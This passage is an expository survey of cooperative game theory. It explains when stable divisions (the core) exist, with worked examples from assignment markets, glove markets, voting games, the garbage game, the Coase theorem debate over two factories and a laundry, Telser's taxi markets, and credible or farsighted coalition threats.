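Stable divisions correspond exactly to competitive prices. In the example, the lowest stable prices for the three houses are $21,000, $20,000 and $19,000, and the highest are $23,000, $21,000 and $20,000. Moving from the lowest prices to the highest raises the sellers' total gain from $8,000 to $12,000 and cuts the buyers' from $8,000 to $4,000. All the sellers do best at the stable division with the highest prices, even though they compete with one another, and all the buyers do best at the one with the lowest.

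Núñez and Rafels, in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*, report that the most a trader can get in a stable division is what they add to the whole market. Seller 2, for example, adds 16 − 10 = 6. In other games, a member may be unable to get this much in any stable division, but in an assignment market everyone on one side can do so at once. They also describe a compromise by Thompson, the midpoint between the two sides' best divisions, which is also stable. Matching without money has a similar conflict between the two sides, and *LP Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (2025) notes interest in finding matchings that are fair to both.

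With many traders, the range of stable prices can be narrow. Shapley and Shubik take an example from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk in which eight people each have an identical horse to sell and ten want to buy one. Five horses change hands, for a total gain of $57, and a stable price must be between $21 and $21.50. The buyer with the sixth-highest valuation, $21, buys nothing and receives nothing. But if this buyer left, the lowest stable price would fall to $20.

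Shapley and Shubik regard this as a weakness of the core, because the sixth buyer gets no credit for keeping the price up. Because sellers without buyers earn nothing, the core also does not reflect the sellers' power to stop all trade by acting together.

### The glove market

A simple assignment game has one player with a left glove and two players with a right glove each. A pair of gloves is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. Either owner of a right glove can leave without reducing the total, so neither can receive more than 0 in a stable division. The only stable division is therefore (1, 0, 0), which gives everything to the owner of the left glove. If one owner of a right glove received 0.1 and the other received nothing, the owner of the left glove could offer the other 0.05 and keep 0.95 instead of 0.9.

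Apartsin and Holzman show that this pattern holds in larger markets in which each player owns one glove. With 100 left gloves and 101 right gloves, each left-glove owner gets 1 and the others get nothing. If two right-glove owners leave, the remaining 99 get 1 each and the left-glove owners get nothing. When the numbers are equal, any division is stable if the left-glove owners all get the same amount, from 0 to 1, and the right-glove owners split the rest equally.

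The possible divisions also depend on who owns the gloves. If one player owns both right gloves and another owns the left one, they can divide the 1 unit in any way, because the owner of the left glove has no one else to trade with. Two owners of right gloves can therefore gain by bargaining as a single player.

But ownership by fewer people does not always help. In an example that Apartsin and Holzman discuss, two players own two left gloves each and three players own one right glove each. They can make three pairs, and the only stable division is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Michael Maschler objected that the owners of left gloves have some power, because if either of them withdrew, the others could make only two pairs. Neither is therefore likely to settle for nothing. Maschler preferred the bargaining set, a solution in which an objection does not count if other players can counter it. In this game,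 it also allows divisions that favour the owners of left gloves, up to (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0).

### When only some groups can form

Law, distance or poor communication may prevent some groups from forming. *The strategy structure of some coalition formation games* (Demange, 2006) studies which lists of allowed groups guarantee a stable outcome whatever the groups are worth. Single players are always on the list. An outcome splits the players into allowed groups and divides each group's worth among its members. It is stable if no allowed group, including one that mixes members of different groups, could earn more than its members receive in total.

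Kaneko and Wooders showed in 1982 that a stable division always exists exactly when every balanced collection of allowed groups contains a partition, meaning that some of its groups cover every player exactly once. *Large Games and Economies with Effective Small Groups* (2015) calls this condition strong balancedness. A minimal balanced collection cannot contain a smaller one, so under this condition each minimal balanced collection of allowed groups must itself be a partition. The players can then always earn as much by splitting into separate groups as they could from any part-time arrangement.

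The condition is also necessary. Suppose some balanced collection contains no partition. Let each of its groups earn 1 per member and let all other groups earn nothing. A part-time arrangement would earn 1 for every player, but any way of splitting the players into groups would earn less, so no outcome is stable. The three pairs of hospitals form such a collection. Demange calls three groups like these a Condorcet triple, because any two share a member but no player belongs to all three.

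Suppose instead that the hospitals lie along a road and that hospitals 1 and 3 can share a machine only if hospital 2 takes part. The pair 13 can no longer form, but the pairs 12 and 23 can each still save 5, and all three hospitals together can save 6. The division (1, 4, 1) is now stable. In any stable division, hospitals 1 and 3 receive at most 1 each, so hospital 2 receives at least 4.

A stable outcome always exists when the players are connected in a tree, which is a network without cycles, and only connected groups can form. We can construct one as follows:

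1. Choose any player as the root, and start with the players farthest from it.
2. For each player, consider the allowed groups in which that player is the member closest to the root. The player's payoff is the most they could keep from any of these groups after paying the other members the payoffs already set for them.
3. Continue until the root has a payoff. The root then forms the group that gave it this payoff, and the player at the top of each remaining branch does the same.

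Every allowed group has one member closest to the root, and that member's payoff is high enough to make the group's total payoff at least equal to the group's worth. With hospital 1 as the root, hospital 3 gets 0, hospital 2 gets 5 − 0 = 5, and hospital 1 gets 6 − 5 − 0 = 1. The resulting division, (1, 5, 0), is stable. If the network contains a cycle, the method no longer guarantees a stable division, because connected groups around the cycle can form a Condorcet triple.

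Assignment games also meet the condition, since only single players and buyer–seller pairs matter. A stable division is no longer guaranteed if a firm can hire several workers. With two firms and three workers, for example, three coalitions form a Condorcet triple: firm 1 with workers 1 and 2, firm 2 with workers 2 and 3, and firm 1 with workers 1 and 3. A stable division may still exist, depending on how much the firms value different teams.

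Demange also studies whether a group could gain by misrepresenting what it wants. Under the Kaneko–Wooders condition, for every allowed group there is a stable outcome that gives the group everything it adds to the other players' total. No stable outcome can give it more, so a group that expects its best stable outcome has no reason to misrepresent its preferences. But when a rule selects a single outcome, any player who could do better in another stable outcome can manipulate the rule.

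Limiting preferences instead of groups can also guarantee a stable outcome. Demange (2023), in *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games*, considers voting without payments, where a winning group can impose any option. For example, people who live along a tree-shaped road network might vote on where to put a public facility, and each prefers a closer site. At least one site is then always stable, whichever groups have the power to win, as long as two groups with no members in common cannot both win.

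### When the core is itself a stable set

Even when the core is non-empty, players may not always be able to move from an unstable division to a stable one. One division dominates another if every member of some group prefers it and the group can earn enough by itself to pay the shares it gives them. A von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set is a set of divisions that do not dominate one another but together dominate every other division of the total that gives each player at least what they could earn alone. Divisions in the core never dominate one another, but some divisions outside the core may not be dominated by any division in it.

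Suppose the hospitals save 8 together and propose the division (4, 4, 0). Hospitals 1 and 3 together receive 4 but could save 5, so they can block this division. However, no division in the core gives any hospital more than 3. Hospitals 1 and 2 would therefore lose by moving to any of them, and hospital 3 can save nothing alone. No division in the core dominates (4, 4, 0), so the core is not a stable set.

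*Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness* (Grabisch and Sudhölter, 2020) works out the general case of three identical players who earn nothing alone. A stable division exists if a pair earns at most two thirds of the total, but the core is a stable set only if a pair earns at most half. For the hospitals, this stricter condition lowers the most the larger machine can cost from $7.5 million to $5 million.

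At $5 million or less, the hospital game is convex, and Shapley proved that the core of a convex game is its only stable set. If a division is outside the core, some group can block it. No smaller group inside the smallest such group, T, can block, so if T's members share the extra amount they could earn, they have a stable division of v(T). The other players then join one at a time, and each receives what they add. Convexity makes the resulting division stable for everyone, and all the members of T prefer it to the original one.

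A simple necessary condition, due to Gillies, is that each player must receive exactly their worth alone in at least one stable division. The hospitals saving 8 do not meet this condition, because each could save nothing alone but gets at least 2 in every stable division. In the glove market with one left glove, the two owners of right gloves meet it, but the owner of the left glove does not, because that owner could get nothing alone but always gets 1. The market's only stable division, (1, 0, 0), does not dominate (0.5, 0.5, 0), because neither owner of a right glove would gain from the change.

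Grabisch and Sudhölter cite a result by Solymosi and Raghavan that fully settles when the core of an assignment game is a stable set. If the gains are listed in a table with the best pairing along the diagonal, the core is a stable set exactly when each diagonal number is at least as large as every other number in its row and column. The housing example fails this condition because seller 2 would gain 6 with buyer 3 in the best pairing but could gain 9 with buyer 2. For games in general, Grabisch and Sudhölter give a test that applies balancedness conditions twice and takes a finite number of steps.

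A game can have a core but no stable set. William Lucas found one with ten players, and Shapley and Shubik showed that a market with ten traders and ten goods can produce that game. They found nothing in the outward form of such markets that distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

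## Classic cases in which no stable division exists

### Three-person majority

Suppose three players divide a prize of 1 by majority vote. Any two can outvote the third and take everything, so each pair has a worth of 1, the same as all three together. A single player has a worth of 0.

As with the three hospitals, satisfying every pair takes one and a half times what one pair can earn, which is 1.5 here, but the players have only 1. Conitzer and Sandholm use the same game, with a prize of 3, as their example of an empty core.

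In any division, the player with the largest share has at least one third of the prize, so the other two have at most two thirds between them and can take the whole prize by voting together. The table shows one series of offers.

| Who agrees | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Players 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
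| Players 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

At each step, the player with nothing offers a deal to one of the other two, and both parties to the deal gain. After three offers, the players are back where they started.

The cycle also occurs without payments between the players. Conitzer and Sandholm also describe a version in which each pair's split is fixed. If x and y pair up, x gets 2 and y gets 1. If y and z pair up, y gets 2 and z gets 1. If z and x pair up, z gets 2 and x gets 1. The player who gets 1 can always get 2 by leaving to pair with the third player, who has nothing.

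Voting on fixed options can also produce a cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b. Two voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so a majority can replace any option with another. Demange attributes the instability to the power of the groups and the voters' preferences. Preferences may rule out a cycle when people vote on where to put a public facility, but when they divide a prize, everyone wants a larger share, so only the voting rule can prevent a cycle.

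### Why a voting game needs a veto

In a voting game, a winning group can take the whole prize of 1 and a losing group gets nothing. The group of all players always wins. A voting game has a stable division if and only if at least one player has a veto, meaning that every winning group includes that player.

If player i has a veto, giving i the whole prize is stable, because every winning group includes i and so receives 1. In any stable division, a player without a veto receives nothing, because some winning group excludes that player and must receive the whole prize. If nobody has a veto, every player would have to receive nothing, but the payoffs must add up to 1, so no stable division exists.

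By the same argument, the core consists of every division in which the players with a veto share the whole prize and everyone else gets nothing. This is why player 4 took everything in Aumann and Dreze's coalition of players 2, 3 and 4, where no group could win without player 4. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If the Council divided a prize under this rule, the ten elected members would get nothing in any stable division, even though a resolution needs at least four of their votes.

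Requiring a larger majority does not produce a stable division unless it gives some voter a veto, and when votes are equal, only a unanimity rule does that. Suppose ten voters have one vote each and nine votes are enough to win. Any nine voters can take the whole prize and get 1/9 each, so keeping all ten from breaking away would require 10/9 of the prize.

Demange describes a rule of the Council of the European Union under which a proposal needs support from 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. No single state is large enough to block a proposal that all the others support. If the Council used this rule alone to divide a fixed sum, some winning group could take more, whatever the division.

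Demange cites a 1975 result by Nakamura that a stable option exists for any preferences if the number of options is below a limit set by the voting rule. The limit is the size of the smallest collection of winning groups with no member common to all of them. For three voters deciding by majority it is 3, so a choice between two options always has a stable outcome. If somebody has a veto, no such collection exists and the number of options is not limited. A divisible prize can be split in infinitely many ways, which exceeds any finite limit.

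### An odd number of people working in pairs

In the lecture notes *Cooperative Games*, Felix Fischer of Queen Mary University of London describes an expedition that has found treasure. It takes two people to carry each piece home. If each piece is worth 1, a group's worth is the number of pairs it can form. With two people, any division of the one piece is stable. With four or any larger even number, the only stable division gives each person one half. With an odd number of people, no division is stable.

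Three people can carry only one piece, and any two of them can carry it without the third, so this is the majority game again. Five people can carry two pieces and earn 2, but they would need 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to satisfy every pair, since a pair earns 0.5 per person on its own. In general, n people need n/2, but if n is odd they earn only (n − 1)/2, so no division is stable.

The person left over can always underbid someone who has a partner. Suppose four of the five people carry the two pieces in pairs and keep 0.5 each. The fifth has nothing and can offer one of the carriers 0.6 to switch partners, which leaves 0.4 for the fifth. The carrier's old partner is now left over and can make a similar offer to someone else. Sharing equally among all five doesn't solve the problem, because everyone then gets 0.4 and any pair can earn 1 together instead of 0.8.

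The shortfall is half a piece however many people there are. With 101 people, the expedition earns 50 pieces, but a stable division would require 50.5. An outsider could make the division stable by adding 1% to the total, and even a small cost of changing partners might be enough to keep the pairs together.

Roommates who can pay each other face a similar problem, except that some pairs gain more from sharing than others. Suppose Ana and Ben would gain 6 by sharing a room, Ana and Cara would gain 5, and Ben and Cara would gain 4. A person living alone gains nothing. The three can gain at most 6 in total, but they would need at least (6 + 5 + 4)/2 = 7.5 to keep every pair from breaking away.

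A stable division exists for three people only if the best pair gains at least as much as the other two pairs combined. If Ben and Cara would gain only 1 by sharing, Ana can take 5, Ben 1 and Cara 0. Cara can then offer Ana at most 5 and Ben at most 1, so neither would gain by joining her.

Having an even number of people does not guarantee a stable division either. Suppose any two of three friends would gain 6 by sharing a room, while a fourth person would gain g with any of them, where g is at most 6. If two friends share one room and the third shares with the fourth person, the total gain is 6 + g. In a stable division, each pair of friends must receive at least 6, so the three friends together must receive at least 9. A stable division therefore exists only if g is at least 3. If g is 2, the total is only 8, and the friends keep competing to room with one another even though everyone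 could have a roommate.

### The garbage game

*On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969) presents a game in which players gain by pushing a cost onto others. Each of n households has one bag of garbage and must dump it in somebody's yard. *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads* (Abe, 2020) explains that a group's worth rests on the assumption that the group dumps its bags on the outsiders and they dump all of theirs on the group.

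Count each bag in a yard as a loss of 1. A group of k households gets rid of its own bags and receives n − k from the outsiders, so for k smaller than n,

v(k) = −(n − k).

All n households together have no outsiders to dump on, so v(n) = −n. With three households, a household alone is worth −2, a pair −1, and all three −3.

Under equal division, each household loses 1. A group of n − 1 households that broke away would receive only one bag, so each member would lose 1/(n − 1) if they split the loss equally. This is less than 1 whenever n is at least 3, so equal division is unstable. Because the households are identical, no other division can be stable either. For every group of n − 1 to stay, the total loss across all households could be at most n/(n − 1), but it is n. With three households, the limit is 1.5 and the actual loss is 3.

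With two households, a loss of 1 each is stable, because each has a worth of −1 alone and they have −2 together. When there are three households, two can combine against the third.

The garbage has to go somewhere, so total losses are always n. A group that leaves gains exactly what the outsiders lose. In the treasure game, by contrast, pairs create value, and the difficulty comes from the person without a partner.

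Payments make the garbage game less stable. Suppose the three households each keep their own bag and cannot pay one another. If two of them plan to dump their bags on the third, each risks being the one that gets the third household's bag in return. That household would still have one bag, so neither is sure to gain. If the two can pay each other, they can split the cost of the third household's bag, and both are sure to gain. Abe cites a result by Hirai and colleagues that, without payments, keeping one's own garbage can be stable if no household has too much of it and households that break away expect the worst response.

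Abe finds that many other outcomes are stable under these assumptions. One is bullying, in which everyone else dumps their garbage on the household with the least garbage, since it has the least power to retaliate. If leavers instead expect the outsiders to act in their own interest, whether separately or as a group, the core is empty even without payments.

### Two factories and a laundry

The best-known dispute about empty cores concerns the Coase theorem. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase discussed how people might bargain over harms such as pollution. George Stigler later gave the name "Coase theorem" to the idea that bargaining solves such problems when it costs nothing. Gonzalez and Marciano (2017), in *De nouveaux éclairages sur le théorème de Coase*, divide the usual versions into two claims: that the parties will reach an efficient outcome, and that they will reach the same outcome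 whoever holds the legal rights. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, writes that Coase did not intend to offer a theorem and used costless bargaining mainly to expose the weaknesses of earlier theory.

Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen challenged the Coase theorem in 1981 with an example in which smoke from two factories, A and B, raises the costs of a laundry, C. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) gives the coalitions' worths when the factories are not liable for the damage.

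| Group | Profit ($) | Gain over acting separately ($) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 3,000 | – |
| B | 8,000 | – |
| C | 24,000 | – |
| A and B | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| A and C | 31,000 | 4,000 |
| B and C | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| A, B and C | 40,000 | 5,000 |

The best outcome is for both factories to close and for the laundry to pay them out of its higher profit. The pairs, however, require

(15,000 + 31,000 + 36,000)/2 = $41,000,

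which is $1,000 more than the three firms can earn. The last column makes the problem easier to see. Each pair gains $4,000, so the three firms would need a gain of $6,000 to satisfy all the pairs, but they gain only $5,000. As with the three hospitals, cooperation among all three produces the highest total but adds too little to what a pair can gain.

If the factories are liable, the laundry can make them close without paying them, so it earns $40,000 and they earn nothing. Guzzini and Palestrini explain that the factories cannot buy permission to continue because the two factories together could offer at most $15,000, while their smoke would cost the laundry 40,000 − 24,000 = $16,000. The liability rule in effect gives the laundry a veto. Any group that includes the laundry can secure $40,000 and any group without it gets nothing, so (0, 0, 40,000) is the only stable division.

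Aivazian and Callen concluded that the Coase theorem can fail with more than two parties, even when bargaining costs nothing. *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (Vind, 1992) reports their view that the theorem cannot be proved when the core is empty. The example is relevant to both claims because the legal rule determines whether the efficient agreement has a stable division.

### Coase's reply

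Coase (1981), in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, accepted Aivazian and Callen's arithmetic but disagreed about what the firms would do. Aivazian and Callen had started from a three-way agreement that paid A $4,750, B $9,750 and C $25,500. B and C together received $35,250 but could earn $36,000 as a pair, so they would leave. A would then offer C a better deal, B would offer A a better deal, and the contracts would keep changing.

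Coase worked through this process, assuming that each new pair split its gain equally and that the pairs formed in a fixed order. After six rounds, the average profits had settled down.

| Arrangement | A ($) | B ($) | C ($) | Total ($) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No agreements | 3,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 35,000 |
| Endless agreements between pairs | 4,333 | 9,333 | 25,333 | 39,000 |
| Three-way agreement | 4,750 | 9,750 | 25,500 | 40,000 |

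All three firms earn more under the three-way agreement than they would on average from endless recontracting. Coase acknowledged that these averages depend on the order of the offers and how the pairs split their gains. But when only two firms cooperate, the three earn a total of just $39,000, so there is always a way to divide the $40,000 that gives every firm more than its average.

Coase also objected that a contract anyone can break at will is a strange kind of contract. The firms could include penalties. In Coase's example, a factory that reopened would pay the laundry $10,000 per period, and if the laundry made a separate deal with one factory, it would pay the other $20,000. No firm would then gain by breaking the agreement.

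Penalties can hold an agreement together once the firms have signed it, but they do not determine which agreement the firms will sign. B and C could sign a contract with the same kind of penalties before A joins, with B earning $10,125 and C $25,875, leaving A with $3,000. All three could still renegotiate by mutual consent and share the extra $1,000, for example by increasing each firm's profit by $333. The outcome would be efficient, but A would end up with much less than the $4,750 in the original agreement. If A and C had signed first, B would lose out instead.

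Guzzini and Palestrini reach a similar result without formal penalties. They assume that a firm that breaks agreements gets a reputation for unreliability, so each new deal costs it more. If this cost is high enough, a pair will stay together until all three firms agree to a change, and the three-way agreement is then stable. They add that their argument doesn't guarantee that the firms will reach the efficient agreement.

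*Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) surveys models in which everyone has full information and any group can make a binding agreement. In these models, permanent agreements often lead to inefficient outcomes when a group's actions affect outsiders. Renegotiation can restore efficiency under some conditions, but not in general.

### Transaction costs and later work

Coase ended by saying that a world without transaction costs, the costs of reaching and enforcing agreements, is worth studying only as a step towards the real one. These costs bring the three firms closer to a stable division only if a three-way agreement costs less than 1.5 times as much as an agreement between two firms. The total needed to keep every pair from breaking away is half the sum of the pairs' profits, so a cost of t₂ for each pair lowers it by 1.5t₂. A cost of t₃ for the three-way agreement lowers the amount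 the firms can divide by t₃.

If every agreement costs $2,000 in legal fees, keeping every pair from leaving requires 41,000 − 3,000 = $38,000. The three firms have 40,000 − 2,000 = $38,000 to divide, so (4,000, 9,000, 25,000) is stable. If an agreement costs a pair $1,000 and all three firms $2,000, keeping every pair from leaving requires $39,500, but the firms have only $38,000. The shortfall grows from $1,000 to $1,500. Guzzini and Palestrini report that Aivazian and Callen, in their 2003 reply to Coase, assumed costs that rise more than proportionally with the number of parties, which makes an empty core more likely. Fixed costs make it less likely.

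Zhao (2013), in *Two Mathematical Versions of the Coase Theorem*, quotes the economist Lester Telser's view that Coase had not addressed the problem the example raised. Zhao proposes carrying out the part-time arrangement behind the balancing weights, so that each pair operates for half its normal time. A and B would work from 8 a.m. to noon, A and C from noon to 4 p.m., and B and C from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. Each firm would still work eight hours, and together they would earn $41,000, which has a stable division of (5,000, 10,000, 26,000). The proposal requires profits to be proportional to hours worked. It also requires the third firm to stay idle during each shift, whereas in the original example that firm operates alone.

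Gonzalez and Marciano report an objection by Jean Magnan de Bornier that the result depends on the two factories gaining from a merger. Without that gain, A and B would be worth 3,000 + 8,000 = $11,000 as a pair, and the requirement would fall from $41,000 to $39,000. The division (4,000, 9,000, 27,000) would then be stable. In this example, the harm to the laundry alone is therefore not enough to rule out a stable division.

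To avoid this objection, Gonzalez and Marciano study one polluter with two victims. They distinguish between harm that the polluter can shift from one victim to the other, as when a farmer moves cattle between neighbours' fields, and harm that it cannot, such as factory smoke that may affect both neighbours whatever they agree. If the polluter isn't liable and cannot shift the harm, a stable division exists, whereas Aivazian and Callen found none with two polluters. A stable division also exists if the polluter needs the consent of both victims. For the other cases, Gonzalez and Marciano give examples with no stable division.

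In *The social cost problem, rights, and the (non)empty core*, Gonzalez, Marciano and Solal (2019) extend the analysis to any number of victims. They prove that an assignment of rights guarantees a stable division only if the rights belong to the polluter or to the entire set of victims. They also show that no assignment can guarantee a stable division that fully compensates the victims unless at least one victim can veto an agreement among everyone else.

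### Taxis, ships and avoidable fixed costs

Telser argued that an empty core can also arise in ordinary markets where sellers have avoidable fixed costs. A seller avoids such a cost by not operating, but otherwise pays it in full whether it has one customer or many. A taxi trip costs about the same with one passenger as with two, and a ship's voyage costs almost as much half empty as full.

Suppose two taxis can each carry two passengers, and a trip costs $6 however many people ride. Three passengers want to make the same journey, and each would pay up to $7.

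| Group | Value of the rides minus trip costs ($) |
|---|---:|
| One taxi and one passenger | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| One taxi and two passengers | 14 − 6 = 8 |
| One taxi and three passengers | 8 |
| Two taxis and two passengers | 8 |
| Two taxis and three passengers | 21 − 12 = 9 |

There are six ways to combine one taxi with two passengers. Each passenger belongs to four of these groups, and each taxi belongs to three. If every group has a weight of one quarter, each passenger's weights add up to one and each taxi's add up to three quarters. The remaining quarter goes to the taxi on its own, which earns nothing. The weighted total is 6 × ¼ × $8 = $12, but the five players have only $9 to divide.

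No fare can balance supply and demand in this market. Above $3, each taxi earns most by carrying two passengers, so the two taxis offer four seats for three people. Below $3, even a full taxi loses money. At exactly $3, a taxi breaks even with two passengers and loses money with one, so the taxis will offer zero, two or four seats but never three.

Suppose two passengers share a taxi for $3.50 each and a third pays $6.50 to ride alone. The third passenger can offer the driver of the shared taxi $5 to replace one of the two passengers. The driver and the third passenger each gain $1.50, and they can give the remaining passenger a small discount to win their support. The displaced passenger can then make a similar offer.

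Telser claimed that such markets may need restraints on competition to work. For example, the taxis could pool their revenue and charge each passenger $4. The three fares would bring in $12, exactly enough for two trips, and everyone would get a ride. But one taxi and two passengers could agree on a fare of $3.50, which would earn the taxi a $1 profit and save each passenger 50 cents. The pool can survive only if something prevents this deal. Economists have used the same reasoning to explain shipping conferences, in which shipping lines agree on freight rates and may also share out sailings or revenue.

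The main problem with this defence of cartels is that a ban on undercutting protects a high price as well as a low one. The two taxis could charge $7 instead of $4, keep the whole $9 gain and leave none for the passengers. Limiting entry to one licensed taxi would give the market a stable division, but the fare would be $7, one passenger would have no ride and the total gain would fall from $9 to $8.

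The argument also weakens as the market grows. With 301 passengers and 151 taxis, the players require 301 × 4 = $1,204 and can earn (150 × 8) + 1 = $1,201. The shortfall is still $3, about one cent per passenger, so a small cost of changing taxis could prevent constant switching. Telser's argument is therefore strongest when each ship or plant is large compared with the market.

Less restrictive remedies may work too. If passengers had to book in advance and pay a fee to cancel, the third passenger could not easily displace someone from a full taxi. Like the penalties in Coase's contract, this would favour whoever booked first, but it would not require the taxis to agree on fares.

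The presence of a cartel is weak evidence of an empty core, because sellers who only want higher profits would adopt the same restraints. Under Telser's explanation, restraints should appear when there is spare capacity but not enough to leave a whole taxi idle, as with three passengers. With four passengers, both taxis are full and a stable division exists. With five, seats are scarce, and a fare of $7 is stable. Telser's explanation therefore doesn't cover restraints that remain in force when every ship is full.

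### Three sources of instability

These cases fail the same test for different reasons. In the majority game, each of several overlapping groups can take everything. In the treasure and taxi games, the work comes in units that do not fit the number of people. In the garbage game, a group can gain by harming outsiders. The table compares the shortfall, the extra amount the players would need for a stable division to exist, as the number of players grows.

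| Game | Shortfall with 3 players | Shortfall with 101 players | What would make a division stable |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Majority vote on a prize of 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | Giving one player a veto |
| Carrying treasure in pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | One more person |
| Dumping garbage | 1.5 | 99.99 | A ban on dumping on others |

Indivisible work matters less in large groups because many people share a small shortfall. Majority voting remains a problem in large groups, since satisfying every group of 51 among 101 voters would take almost twice the prize. The dumping problem gets worse with size, because 99 of 100 households can push nearly all of their losses onto the remaining one. If dumping were banned, each household would have a worth of −1 alone and could do no better in a group, so it would be stable for each to keep its own bag.

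The laundry example combines two of these causes. The factories' smoke harms an outsider, and every pair of firms can gain almost as much as all three. Either of two changes is enough to produce a stable division. Making the factories liable for the smoke removes the threat of harm and gives the laundry all $40,000. Preventing the factories from merging weakens one of the overlapping pairs and leaves them a total of at least $11,000.

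## Whether a threat to leave is credible

Under strong stability, a division fails if some group could earn more by leaving, even if that group would then fall apart. In Shapley and Shubik's four-player game, players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 1 as a trio, but so can any two of them. If the four divide their 2 units as (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.1), players 1, 2 and 3 receive 0.9 in total and could earn 1, so the trio blocks the division. But once the trio had left, any two of its members could drop the third and keep the whole unit. It seems odd to reject a division because of a threat from a group that could not stay together.

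### Why ignoring empty threats changes nothing

Debraj Ray answered this objection in *Credible Coalitions and the Core* (1989). Whenever some group blocks a division, a strongly stable group blocks it too, so ignoring threats from groups that aren't strongly stable leaves the core unchanged. To prove this, take a division x of v(S) that at least one group blocks.

1. Among the blocking groups, choose one with the fewest members and call it T. Its members could earn e = v(T) − x(T) more than they receive.
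2. Let them leave and split e equally. Each member i then gets y_i = x_i + e/|T|, where |T| is the number of members. These payoffs add up to v(T), and every member gains.
3. Take any smaller group R inside T. It has fewer members than T, so it does not block x, and x(R) ≥ v(R). Since y gives each member more than x does, y(R) > v(R), and R does not block y either.

So y is a stable division of v(T), and T is strongly stable. Mareš's argument finds a strongly stable group by shrinking the blocking group step by step, whereas Ray's starts from the smallest blocking group. In the four-player example, players 1 and 2 together receive 0.5 but could earn 1. They can leave and split the 1 into 0.45 and 0.55, and neither could earn anything alone.

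A stricter test would count a departure only if no smaller group could credibly break it up, where the smaller group's own departure must pass the same test. The core stays the same, because no group inside T blocks y at all.

If the three hospitals divide their savings equally, each gets $2 million, and the smallest groups that can block this division are pairs. Two hospitals that leave with $2.5 million each are strongly stable as a pair, so their threat to leave is credible and the equal division still fails.

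The proof requires that T can choose how to share its earnings. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Unbinding Core for Coalitional Form Games*, study groups that cannot. In their example, three hunters earn 7 each if they hunt a stag together, and two earn 8 each if they do. Hunters who hunt hares earn 2 each. Two hunters would normally block (7, 7, 7), but each hunter decides separately what to hunt, so the pair might earn only 2 each. If a group leaves only when every possible result is better for all its members, (7, 7, 7) is stable. Abe and Funaki note that under this cautious rule, requiring threats to be credible can change which divisions are stable.

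The proof also requires that a group's worth stay the same after others have left. In *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra discuss a model of political power, due to Acemoglu and co-authors, in which a group's worth changes when others leave. Three players have power 4, 5 and 6 and share a prize of 1 in proportion to their power. Any group with more than half the power of the current rulers can throw out the rest. Players 1 and 2 could remove player 3 and raise their shares from 0.27 and 0.33 to 0.44 and 0.56. But player 2 would then hold more than half of the pair's power and could remove player 1, which was impossible while all three ruled. The weaker member of any pair would face the same danger and so refuses to join, and the three stay together even though every pair blocks.

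### The one-step objection

Ray's argument covers groups that break away from a coalition and smaller groups that break away from those, but not offers from players left behind. After hospitals 1 and 2 leave with 2.5 each, hospital 3 can lure hospital 1 away by offering it a share of 3. Hospital 2 then gets nothing, although it had 2 before anyone left. If hospital 2 foresaw this, it might refuse to leave.

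Wu and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that some divisions outside the core can last. In one of their games, each player earns 1 alone, players 1 and 2 earn 6 together, the other two pairs earn 5 each, and all three earn 8. The only division in the core is (3, 3, 2). Under (3, 3.5, 1.5), players 1 and 3 receive 4.5 in total and could earn 5 by leaving together. But if they left, player 2 could offer player 1 up to 5 to switch partners. Player 3 would then end up with 1 instead of 1.5, and so has a reason to stay.

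Wu and colleagues also argue that some divisions in the core will not last, because the core considers only the first departure. In their example, each player earns 1 alone, players 1 and 2 earn 5 together, the other pairs earn 3, and all three earn 7. The division (1.2, 3.9, 1.9) is in the core, and player 1 would earn only 1 alone after leaving. But players 1 and 2 would then form a pair. Each could insist on at least 2 of the pair's 5, because player 3 can offer either of them up to 2. Player 1 would therefore end up with at least 2 instead of 1.2. For this reason, Wu and colleagues accept only divisions that give players 1 and 2 between 2 and 4 each, whereas the core allows them as little as 1.

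The argument is sound if the three players can no longer reach a joint agreement once player 1 has left. But all three could then gain by reuniting, since they earn 1 less in total when player 3 is left out. Player 2's payoff has dropped from 3.9 to at most 3, and player 3's from 1.9 to 1, so both would do better by insisting on the old division. If both refuse to pair up with player 1, player 1 gets only 1 and gains by going back to 1.2. Refusing also lowers their own payoffs in the meantime, though, and player 3 might give in and accept a partnership with player 1 that gives each of them 1.5. Whether player 1 gains by leaving therefore depends on how the others respond.

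### Farsighted stability

In theories of farsighted stability, players judge a move by the final outcome it leads to and ignore what they earn along the way. One outcome farsightedly dominates a second if a series of moves leads from the second to the first, and every group that moves prefers the final outcome to the situation it leaves.

Suppose two players earn 1 each at outcome a, 0 each at b and 10 each at c. Only player 1 can move from a to b, and only player 2 can move from b to c. Outcome a is in the core, because player 1 would lose by moving to b. A farsighted player 1 would move anyway, expecting player 2 to continue to c.

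John Harsanyi proposed this kind of dominance in 1974 to correct von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets. In a farsighted stable set, no outcome farsightedly dominates another, and every outcome outside the set is farsightedly dominated by one inside it. In Harsanyi's version, a group that leaves can also dictate how the outsiders divide their payoffs. A result by Béal and co-authors implies that, under mild conditions, these sets then exclude the entire interior of the core, which consists of the divisions that give every smaller group strictly more than it could earn alone.

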